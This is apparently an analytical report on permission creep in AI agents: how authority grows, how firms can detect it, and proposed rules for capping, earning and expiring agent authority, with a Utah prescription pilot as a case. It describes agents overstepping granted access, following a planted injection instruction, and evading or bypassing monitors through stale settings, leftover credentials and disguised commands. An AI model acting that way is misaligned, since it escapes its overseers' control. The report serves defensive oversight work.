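All three explanations are probably partly true, in proportions that vary between workplaces. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the number of requests and the length of the harmless record independently, and plant errors whose danger they know. None of these studies did so. The remedy depends on the cause. A firm whose reviewers are justifiably confident can leave its process unchanged, and one with overloaded reviewers can hire more or send them fewer requests. If the cause is habituation, a new reviewer would help for a while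 and then become habituated too.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code points in the other direction. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. The more experienced users were also the most likely to let the agent run without approving each action. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

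If so, people could be giving up less oversight than a falling rate of careful approvals suggests. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports this: 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Someone who watches the work as a whole may also notice a problem that no single prompt would reveal, such as an agent that has misunderstood the task.

The rise has other possible causes, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, which pushed beginners toward using approval prompts rather than interrupting. Because the rate is measured per turn, it could rise without users watching more closely if experienced users let each turn run longer, which gives them more time to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist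 anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

People seldom interrupt to prevent harm. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The other published reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers named the agent misunderstanding the task as a common reason to step in, but only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

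So experienced users do seem to stay involved, mainly to keep the work on course. That is useful, but it is weak protection against an action that takes seconds and can't be undone, because the user has to interrupt in time. An approval prompt at least holds the action back until somebody answers.

### When the automatic check is better than the person

If people catch one dangerous command in seven and a classifier catches eight in nine, the classifier seems clearly better. Some evidence from real use also favors it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Engineers can also fix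 a classifier for everyone at once. After Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, shared successful attacks with Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

But a better check on each action doesn't establish whether the agent should have so much authority. The classifier can stop some actions that go beyond the request. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch. In permission creep, however, each action may match what somebody asked for. If the firm with the support mailbox tells its agent in month 8 to merge duplicate customer records, every merge is within the request, and a classifier has no basis for blocking them, even though nobody ever assessed the agent for this job.

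A better check can even encourage a firm to expand its agent's permissions. Replacing the testers with the classifier would cut the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86% to 11%. Suppose the firm therefore moves its agent from sending replies, where an error costs $50 in the earlier illustration, to bulk deletion, where one costs $20,000. Each dangerous action the agent attempts would then cost $2,200 on average, about fifty times the $43 expected with the testers checking replies.

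Anthropic reports that among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. Some of these users may already have been more productive developers. To the extent that auto mode causes the increase, it spares people permission prompts but gives them more code to review, when reviewers already have too much to do.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' results. A person who reviews two important changes a week is in a different position from one who is answering a fiftieth prompt. The occasional review is more like approving a plan, and users reject plans fairly often. It works only if someone decides in advance which changes count as high-stakes and updates that decision when the agent takes on new work. Approval prompts gave users at least a weak reminder of what their agent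 was doing. Once the prompts are gone, the firm has to find another occasion to ask whether the agent should still be able to do it.

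## How permission creep could be detected

An incident would give a firm a reason to reconsider its agent's authority, but permission creep can happen without one. The firm with the support mailbox had recorded no incidents any of the four times it expanded its agent's work. The count may stay at zero even after serious errors become possible. If the agent carries out ten bulk operations a month and each has a 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 74% chance that none goes wrong in the first three months (0.99^30). The count would then be the same as when the agent only read mail, although a single error could now cost $20,000, as in the earlier illustration. Removing a check can also keep the count low, because fewer people are looking for errors.

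An access review can find excess access even when there has been no incident. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that helped a financial business verify its customers' identities. A review found that the agent could do things that no individual case required and no role justified, although nobody had abused any of its tools. The business had given the agent broad access from the start because its access system couldn't tie a credential to one agent's task. The problem was therefore the original grant, not permission creep, but an incident count would have missed either.

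A firm can look for signs of creep in the agent's access, in how people check its work, and in the reasons people give for extending its authority.

### Signs in the access

The most direct method is to compare what the agent can do now with its baseline from the last full assessment. Comparing it with last month is much weaker. Suppose an agent can take 100 types of action without asking anyone, and a rule flags any single change that adds more than 25%. Five increases of 20% would bring the total to 249, about 2.5 times the agent's original authority, without triggering the rule. The same 25% limit applied to the baseline would flag the second increase, which brings the total to 144. At one 20% increase a month, the agent's authority would grow almost ninefold in a year.

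Safety engineers know this fault from physical plants. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool and raised the alarm's temperature threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. A firm that resets its baseline for comparison every month likewise loses early warning of permission creep.

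Counting types of action is crude because it gives the right to delete records in bulk the same weight as the right to read a calendar. A firm should separately count the types of irreversible action that the agent can take without human involvement. That number is often small enough that any increase is worth checking. The count should also include what the agent can approve for others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to grant someone else access to it, which a review that checks permissions one at a time can miss.

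To make such comparisons, the firm needs a baseline record that covers approval steps as well as permissions. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a structured file that lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval steps and logging, along with a program that compares two versions of the file. The researchers wrote files for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and the program identified all 33. Because they edited the files themselves, the test did not cover changes that go unrecorded. If a manager tells staff to stop reading drafts and nobody updates the file, the program cannot detect the change.

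Some permission creep does not appear in any list of grants. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues classified as overextended authority, the user had granted no further permission, but the original grant came to be treated as lasting longer or applying more widely.

A list of grants with their dates and owners is enough to check for two simpler signs. One is an exception that is still active after its end date. According to *Always-On Agents*, a user's consent can run out while the permission based on it stays in force, and most systems have no way to detect this. The other is a grant without an owner. Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, and that security teams become the owners by default when nobody else is named. Permission creep can occur without either sign, because somebody may renew every exception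 automatically and the named owner may have left the company.

### Granted and used permissions

Cloud services record which permissions a program holds and which it uses, so a firm can look for unused permissions. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, its Permission Creep Index scored each identity, meaning a person, program or machine with its own login, by comparing the permissions it was granted with those it used. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* lists two inputs to the score: the high-risk permissions that an identity held but didn't use, such as rights to modify or delete information, and the number of resources it could reach. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with 33 and below counting as low and 68 and above as high. The software updated the index every hour, and a dashboard showed its change over 7 days and its trend over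 90 days.

Despite its name, the index measured idle access, not growth in authority. An identity that used all its permissions and reached few resources got a low score. By month 8, the mailbox agent would regularly use its right to delete records, so that right would not count as unused. An agent with broad, idle access since its first day could score high without any creep. Removing an approval step would not raise the score, and a 90-day trend could not show growth over eight months.

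Microsoft stopped selling the product that contained the index in April 2025 and retired it that November. Microsoft said customers of another product, Defender for Cloud, could keep using the index there, but *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* lists the index as deprecated from February 2, 2026. Its replacement looks for role assignments that an identity has not used for 90 days, which Microsoft says is more accurate and less noisy. It doesn't evaluate identities less than 90 days old. On Amazon's cloud, it also excludes the identities of serverless functions and compute instances, which probably include those of many agents.

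Idle permissions can build up in different ways, which a single score can't distinguish. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates permissions that a task never needed from those it needed earlier and no longer does. Its example is an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and then sends a message. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, two are unneeded at each of the three steps, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is zero plus one plus two, or three. In both cases, two unneeded permissions remain at the last step. The total falls to zero only if each permission also expires after use.

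The researchers applied these measures to 12 workflows they had constructed. Agents with full access had an average total of 117, compared with 26 for agents that had only the access the task needed, but the leftover part was 13 for both. The researchers also had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, handle a simulated mailbox containing a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with the planted instruction, succeeding in the nine where it still had permission to send and failing in the three where that permission had expired. This shows that leftover access can matter, but the software started with exact information about which permission each step required, which a real firm would have to work out.

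Regular use of a permission doesn't show that an agent needs it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Those unnecessary permissions would appear in a usage log as regularly used.

People therefore have to interpret the records. Software can't tell whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work, or whether an agent's access still suits its role in the business. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends that software analyze access continually and alert people as soon as anyone changes an agent's permissions. It also recommends that people check the findings weekly and hold formal reviews, more often for riskier agents. AWS warns that nobody acts on the findings if the process is only automated, and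 that manual reviews alone are too infrequent to catch drift in time.

### Signs in the checking

Where people still approve an agent's actions, the approval log shows how often they reject actions, how long they take to decide and how many they approve in a row. A falling rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell whether reviewers have become less attentive or the agent has improved.

Time per decision can be a misleading measure of how carefully people check an agent's work. In Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers on GitHub, the typical delay before a review grew much longer, even as reviewers wrote fewer comments. That delay included time in the queue because it was measured from when the agent submitted its work. A firm should measure from when the reviewer opens the item, but even then a shorter time needn't mean worse checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026)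 reports that people using a new display for agents' work found errors faster and felt more confident, with no meaningful change in accuracy. An alarm triggered by shorter review times would have been false there, and the reviewers' confidence would also have been misleading.

The length of an approval streak depends on the agent's error rate as well as on the reviewer. A reviewer who catches every error by an agent that fails 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of approving 100 actions in a row. If the agent fails 5% of the time, that chance is only 0.6%, so the same streak would be suspicious. Yu and colleagues propose sending long streaks to a second reviewer, rotating reviewers, and showing each reviewer their approval trend beside data on later defects. They didn't test any of these measures.

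Planted test prompts avoid the problem because the firm knows the right answer. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes giving reviewers some prohibited or ambiguous requests and measuring correct rejections, decision time and workload. For the mailbox agent, software could add a draft that offers a refund to the wrong customer, record whether staff stop it, and make sure it is never sent. Anthropic used this method in its experiment with 1,053 testers, but each tester saw only one planted command. To detect a decline, a firm would need to test its own staff repeatedly, and such repeated tests seem to exist only as a proposal.

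### How many planted prompts a firm would need

Suppose a firm wants to detect a fall in its reviewers' catch rate from 17% to 5%, the early and late rates among Anthropic's testers. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. With p₁ and p₂ for the two catch rates and p̄ for their average, the standard formula for the number of planted prompts in each period is

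n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is 11%, and n is about 105 per period, or 210 for the comparison. A support team that checks 10,000 drafts a month could include 105 planted drafts each month, about 1% of the total. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need about 210 working days per period to keep the same proportion.

Firms whose reviewers start out careful need fewer planted prompts to detect a decline. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% takes about 23 planted prompts per period. A small test can also reveal that a check hardly works. If reviewers miss all 20 planted errors, the firm can be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 14% of such errors.

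These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but 105 answers from three people are weak evidence about the rest of the staff. People may also get better at the test. Participants in the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. If a firm's staff improve in the same way, practice could hide a decline in their everyday checking. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. The measured detection rate is therefore probably too high, especially if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones.

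The method also works worst for the highest-stakes actions, which tend to be rare. A firm that carries out ten bulk deletions a month can't plant 105 dangerous ones among them.

### Signs in the reasoning

The third place to look is the requests, tickets and meeting notes that explain why people extended an agent's authority. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, offers a method for deciding what to look for. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption on which safety depends has broken or become dangerously weak. For each assumption, an organization writes down how and when to check it and what to do if it fails. It should decide on the action in advance, because people who decide after a warning are more likely to explain it away.

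The mailbox firm might have assumed at launch that the agent could not contact customers. Someone could check each week whether the agent's credential allowed it to send mail. If it did, the firm would suspend that access until someone had assessed the change. Leveson recommends asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than how likely it is to. This suits agents because a clean record makes failure seem unlikely even though it is still possible.

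Choosing indicators this way also keeps their number down. NASA's shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and Leveson writes that none of them helped predict it. She also analyzed the safety organization that NASA set up afterwards. Among the dangers she identified are that waivers become routine and that safety reviews take so long that engineers start to work around them. A rise in review time would therefore be a useful early sign. A water treatment plant that tried a related method identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff, and adopted 14. Nobody seems to have tested such a program on AI agents.

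Three signs of permission creep follow from the earlier evidence on O-rings and clean records. The first is a near miss that people close without changing anything. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on security incidents during AI evaluations, reports that signals observed at OpenAI in late May were not escalated, and that evaluations resumed after a partial fix. OpenAI acknowledged that weak responses to early warnings had contributed to what followed. Closing a near miss can be right if staff understand the cause and know that it can't recur, so the warning sign is a closed ticket without an explanation.

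Another sign is a request justified by "no incidents so far." Whoever reads it should check whether the clean record includes the kind of action requested.

The last sign is a shift in the burden of proof, as happened on the night before the Challenger launch. In a firm, this might appear as a note saying that an extension will go ahead unless security staff can show that it is dangerous. The firm can also count how many requests reviewers refuse or narrow. A count of zero over a year is worth investigating, although it doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality, since people may ask only for what they expect to get.

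Keeping these reasons would also help researchers. *Deviant Machines* treats normalization of deviance at the organizations it covers as a hypothesis, because one episode at each can't show that deviance was repeatedly accepted, and no decision history is long enough to test the hypothesis.

### Watching ordinary work

Written reasons show what people were willing to put on record. To see what happens in practice, airlines use line operations safety audits. According to the FAA (2006), the US aviation regulator, trained observers sit in the cockpit's spare seat on regular flights and record conditions and the crew's performance. The data are confidential and pilots face no penalty. The FAA compares the audit to an annual physical.

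Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that the audits assume crews make errors and meet hazards every day, and that what matters is how crews handle them. Observers can therefore learn from a flight that ends without incident. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says the data indicate an organization's strengths and weaknesses. The FAA reports that follow-up studies at Continental Airlines showed a sizable improvement in safety and crew performance, though other changes at the airline may have contributed.

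A firm could similarly have someone sit with its support staff for a few days each quarter. The observer would note which drafts staff read to the end, which errors they fix without recording them, and what they do when the queue is long. The unrecorded fixes are near misses that don't appear in an approval log. People may read more carefully while someone is watching, so the observer will probably see better checking than usual. This too is only an idea borrowed from aviation, and no published trial has tested it on agents.

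### The support mailbox, month by month

To see when each kind of sign would raise an alarm, suppose the firm keeps all the records described above and the following events occur. In month 2, a worker spots a refund addressed to the wrong customer and closes the ticket with "corrected before sending". In month 3, a manager ends the staff check because there have been no complaints. In month 5, the manager cites the good replies as a reason to let the agent edit records. In month 8, a database administrator objects to bulk deletion, and the manager asks for proof that the agent will do damage.

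| Month | Access | Checking | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No alarm; the firm records the baseline | Staff correct the list of urgent mail | No alarm; the firm writes down that the agent can't contact customers |
| 1 | Alarm: permission to manage drafts also allows sending | Planted drafts give a starting catch rate | Alarm: the launch assumption is false |
| 2 | Month 1 alarm still open | Alarm if the catch rate has fallen | Alarm: a near miss closed without change |
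| 3 | Alarm only if the baseline lists approval steps | Alarm: the check has ended | Alarm: "no complaints" is the ground |
| 5 | Alarm: the agent can change customer records | Nothing left to measure | Alarm: evidence about replies used for records |
| 8 | Alarm: the agent can delete records in bulk | Nothing left to measure | Alarm: the objector has to prove harm |

The earliest warning comes in month 1, two months before the firm thinks it is letting the agent send mail. Someone has to read what the permission covers to notice it, because a request for "drafts" sounds harmless even when it includes the right to send. A search for permissions unused for 90 days would miss the problem, because the agent starts sending mail after about two months.

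Alerts for changed permissions would go off in months 1, 5 and 8, but not in month 3, when the firm removes the staff check. The checking signs can reveal a decline in month 2, in time to inform the decision to end the check, but they can't be measured once the check is gone. A dashboard might then show zero rejections, which looks like a perfect record, so the firm should treat the end of a measurement as itself an alarm.

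The reasoning signs would appear at every expansion in this example, but only because the manager wrote down frank reasons. If the tickets were vaguer, the firm could detect the creep only by noticing that the assumption made at launch no longer held.

### False alarms, gaming and cost

Excess access is so common that an alarm for it would go off almost everywhere and wouldn't show security staff where to start. In a 2023 report, Microsoft found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they had, and that over 60% had used none in the previous 90 days. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Some idle permissions are also necessary, such as the right to restore a backup in an emergency.

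Comparison with a baseline produces fewer alarms, but it also flags planned growth. This does little harm if an alarm leads only to an assessment. Planted tests produce false alarms by chance. A firm that makes twelve independent comparisons a year, each with the 5% error rate used above, has a 26% chance of at least one false sign of decline.

People can also game all of these measures once they are judged by them. Staff can reject a few harmless drafts to look attentive, or leave a prompt open for a minute before approving it. A team can split a large extension into small ones, or have its agent use a permission once a month so that the permission never looks idle. Colleagues can warn each other about planted drafts. Leveson suggests assigning monitoring to an independent group instead of to managers under conflicting pressures. Airlines protect their audits by promising not to penalize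 pilots. Without that promise, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, pilots are under strong pressure to fake their performance.

The measures themselves take modest amounts of staff time. Reading 105 planted drafts at three minutes each takes a little over five hours, though someone also has to write them. A one-hour access review every quarter for 100 agents takes 400 hours a year. The attention needed to act on the findings is scarcer. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the accident noted most of the practices that led to it, and the company never corrected them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50. A firm that adds alarms without adding reviewers may leave more alarms unread.

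Permission creep does at least allow time for a response, since a weekly or monthly check can catch authority that grows over eight months.

### What outsiders cannot see

The developer of an agent's model sees only part of this. Anthropic could count approvals and standing rules across Claude Code's users, and examined flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. But the requests that reach a developer don't show everything a firm's credential would allow, or whether a worker read a draft before it went out. The developer also can't know why a manager ended the check, or what the firm assumed at launch. It may see the mailbox agent start sending messages in month 3 but not know whether the firm has assessed the change.

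A cloud provider can record each permission and each use of it, but not the conversation in which someone decided that replies no longer needed checking. An outside auditor could ask for those records, if they exist. Dutta and Moharir scored how well someone could reconstruct an incident from the records of their 13 agents. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.0.

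Governments have even less information. Pistillo and colleagues write that leading AI companies only voluntarily and sporadically disclose how much of their own research they hand over to agents, and that each company uses its own metrics. Ordinary firms that use agents may publish nothing. Only the firm using an agent can combine the access records, the results of planted tests and the reasons for each extension. But it can't measure how far the agent's authority has grown if nobody recorded what that authority was at the start.

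## Rules for extending and withdrawing authority

Once a firm finds that an agent's authority has grown, someone must decide whether to keep, extend or reduce it. Researchers proposed several rules for this in 2026. The rules differ mainly in what an agent can earn through a good record, and in what happens when the agent or its surroundings change.

### A fixed ceiling with earned authority below it

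A ceiling is a limit on authority that the person making the grant fixes in advance, and that no record of good performance can raise. In the model that Zhang and Zhang propose, the ceiling B is the set of effects the agent may ever have on protected resources under that grant. The grant also sets the agent's starting authority, which may be much smaller. As the work changes, the software around the agent proposes a new level of authority, and a monitor outside the agent's control applies one rule:

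P = P_proposed ∩ B

The active authority P is whatever appears in both the proposal and the ceiling. Reductions are always allowed. Any other change, including swapping one right for another, requires the kind of evidence the grant specified.

Suppose the mailbox firm's ceiling covers reading, drafting, sending and editing single customer records, and the agent starts with reading and drafting. Good work can earn it the right to send and later to edit. When a manager proposes bulk deletion in month 8, the monitor rejects it, however well the agent has performed. The firm can allow bulk deletion only by making a new grant.

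A separate test determines whether the grant remains valid after a change. The grant lists the kinds of change it allows, which Zhang and Zhang call a transition envelope. The firm might accept new notes in the agent's memory but not a model from a different vendor. If the vendor changes, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the agent isn't trying to do anything new. The envelope can also cover the task's phase, so that a coding agent loses its grant when it moves from testing to deployment.

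Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceilings its user has issued, however often it changes. For an action a that the monitor admits while the system is in state S, the core of the proof is a chain of inclusions:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

Eff(S, a) is the set of effects the action actually has, and Req(a) is the set of effects the monitor has verified that the action requests. The actual effects must be within the requested effects, the requested effects within the active authority, and the active authority within the ceiling.

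The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the monitor never underestimates what an action can do, that helper agents get no more authority than their parent, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. In the fuller version of the theorem, each action must have a single grant that justifies it, so that an agent can't combine two narrow grants to do something neither was meant to allow.

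Zhang and Zhang show how a monitor can fail when its information is out of date. A coding agent is allowed to run tests but has no network tool. The surrounding software then reloads its settings and adds a network service without updating the monitor. When the agent runs the tests, the output goes to a remote server. The monitor allows this every time because it detects only a permitted test. An agent that finds a leftover credential could also bypass the monitor if the service accepts the credential directly.

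Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an action serves the user's purpose. It also limits each effect separately, so an agent could read a secret under one grant and reveal it in a message under another without exceeding either ceiling.

Below the ceiling, Zhang and Zhang accept weak evidence, such as passed tests or a low error rate. An agent that manipulates this evidence can at worst reach the ceiling, which the user has already accepted. A scheme with several stages is therefore only as safe as the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct. Promotion to a stage that grants a dangerous right must depend on something the agent can't supply, such as an outside evaluation or a fresh human signature. This seems right, and it is a good reason to base the ceiling on what the firm could survive rather than on how well it expects the agent to perform.

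### Promotion by clean record

Taneja and Weber offer a more detailed rule for earning authority. Their software sorts actions into 33 classes and keeps a separate record for each combination of class and resource. Approved replies therefore don't count toward permission to delete, and an agent may edit documentation unattended in one code repository but still need approval in another. Each approval adds one to the count, and a rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches a threshold, the class "graduates" and the agent no longer has to ask.

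Thirteen of the classes never graduate, however good the record, because the damage they cause may be impossible to undo. They include running code fetched from the internet, reading credentials, deleting data, deploying software and changing access rights.

For the other 20 classes, they propose deriving the threshold from the failure rate the firm will tolerate, using the zero-failure bound:

| Class of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Expected reviews, with resets |
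|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 |

The last column assumes that the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate. Their software does not use these thresholds yet. It applies one number to every class that can graduate, and the default is ten, the figure they criticize in their paper.

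Taneja and Weber tested the rule against graduation by telling an agent to install add-on packages whose documentation included an action from one of the thirteen classes. The agent attempted such an action for 23 of 53 packages, and the software stopped it every time. The software did worse on disguised commands, detecting an average of 52% across eight ways of rewriting a dangerous command. It detected none of the commands that downloaded a script in one step and ran it in another, because it checks each command separately. An agent with access to the same computer could also edit the settings that switch the check on.

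A rejection can reset the count only while someone is reviewing the agent's work, and graduation ends that review. The agent could then get worse without losing its status, unless the firm keeps checking a sample of its work. A new model would also inherit its predecessor's count, because the record is tied to the resource and the class of action.

### Authority tied to current evidence

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent's authority should shrink as readily as it grows. A firm first collects evidence about the agent, such as test results. Software then checks whether each item is still valid and, separately, whether it applies to current conditions. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims about the agent, for example that it uses its tools reliably. The firm's policy determines how much authority those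 claims justify, always below a ceiling.

The difference between valid and applicable evidence matters most when the agent has not changed. Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets, and then a severe disruption begins. The test report is still genuine and recent, but it covers different conditions. Depending on the policy, the software could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict the agent to making recommendations. If the evidence applies again, the agent can regain its authority.

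Withdrawing authority does little good if actions approved earlier still go ahead. Shajari therefore numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the number to every approval. In one example, the software approves an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. Before the order reaches the broker, a checkpoint rejects it because its number is out of date, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. The same check would help the mailbox firm if staff approved a bulk merge on Monday and found a fault in the matching rule on Tuesday, before the merge ran.

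This design works only if someone has listed the conditions that matter, because the software can't react to a change that nobody linked to the evidence. It also can't recall an order already sent to a broker that doesn't take part in the check. Because one number covers all of an agent's authority, lowering a trading limit also cancels unrelated approvals.

The tests so far are narrow. Shajari ran scripted scenarios in one trading setup with a simulated broker. The scenarios covered reducing authority, restoring it and rejecting outdated orders. The tests are evidence that the program works as designed in those scenarios, but Shajari acknowledges that they don't show it would prevent harm or work in other fields.

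### Access that expires

All three designs can include an expiry rule, so that access ends by default. Zhang and Zhang give each grant a budget of protected actions. A firm that wants its agent to merge 40 duplicate records could grant 40 merges, and the forty-first would fail even if nobody remembered to revoke access. A deadline also ends access automatically, but a fast agent can do a lot before it arrives.

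Zhang and Zhang also suggest removing any right that the agent has not used within a set number of steps, or since the task last entered a new phase. This requires no human attention and counters the tendency of earned authority to rise to the ceiling and stay there. It doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because the agent can regain the right the same way it first earned it. It also leaves in place any right the agent uses regularly, such as the mailbox agent's right to delete records, which only an expiry date or a budget would end.

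### How the rules handle the six routes

The table compares these rules across the six ways in which an agent's authority can grow.

| Route of growth | Ceiling and envelope | Promotion by record | Current evidence | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission outlasts its task | Limits the harm; removes nothing without an expiry rule | Leaves it in place | Removes it if the policy makes authority depend on the task | Removes it |
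| Standing approval replaces prompts | Can suspend the grant if the approval policy changes | Sets the evidence required | Can bring the prompts back | Ends the approval |
| Inherited credentials | Limits helpers, if every action passes the monitor | Still stops the severe classes it recognizes | Works only where a checkpoint controls the action | Shortens the exposure |
| More consequential phase | Suspends the grant if the envelope excludes the phase | Starts a new count if the action is in a new class | Works if the firm listed the phase | Works if access ends with the phase |
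| Old permission reaches more | Works only if the ceiling excludes the new material | Misses it | Works if the firm listed the dependency | Catches it at renewal, if someone looks |
| Agent changes | Suspends the grant if the envelope excludes the change | Carries the old count over | Rechecks the evidence | Catches it at renewal, if someone looks |

Permission creep is hardest to control when an old permission starts to give access to more than it once did, because neither the permission nor the agent changes. In the earlier example of a payroll file saved in a shared folder, a ceiling that excludes payroll data would still work, but only if the monitor can recognize payroll data.

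Promotion by record has the most gaps, since it has a narrower purpose than the others. It determines when to stop asking about one class of action, and a firm could use it for that beneath a ceiling. The combination still depends on the monitor covering every action, so it would not protect a firm whose agent works through an employee's unrestricted login.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In a real case of planned expansion, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions in Utah. State and federal laws technically don't allow this. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene.

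The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. In phase one, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, physicians review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Throughout, the system may renew only drugs on an approved list, and it may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The agreement lasted 12 months, and the state could end it at any time.

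Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class during the first phase. That is stricter than the signed agreement, which set the threshold at 250 patients overall. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the overall figure. The state has since adopted a rule close to the one Medical Economics reported. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now becomes eligible for phase two after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must approve each move. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If those are the groups, the minimum number of reviews before the whole list can enter phase two has risen from 250 to at least 2,250.

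Even if all 250 renewals in a group were correct, the zero-failure bound would only rule out error rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. When they didn't approve one, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If the other 3% were all errors, that would be about 8 in 250, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise to nearly 6%.

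The true rate of harmful errors is probably lower, because physicians can reasonably disagree about a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. However, the five-month results came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the company stood to gain authority from them. The state has begun an independent review. An outside team that attacked the system also found possible vulnerabilities, which a count of ordinary renewals would not reveal.

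A count of 250 alone therefore can't justify the move to phase two. The original agreement named benchmarks, including the rate at which physicians agreed with the system, but set no numbers for them. The office now says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate, and that a tool that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. This is better than promotion on a schedule, but the count can still mislead. The drug list puts aspirin and apixaban, a prescription blood thinner, in the same class. If that class is one group, 250 renewals mostly for aspirin would reveal little about how the system handles apixaban.

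The system may also change between the count and the promotion. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the tuned system would approve the kinds of cases that the earlier version passed to a physician, and the earlier record contains no such approvals. The agreement does not require the count to restart after such a change.

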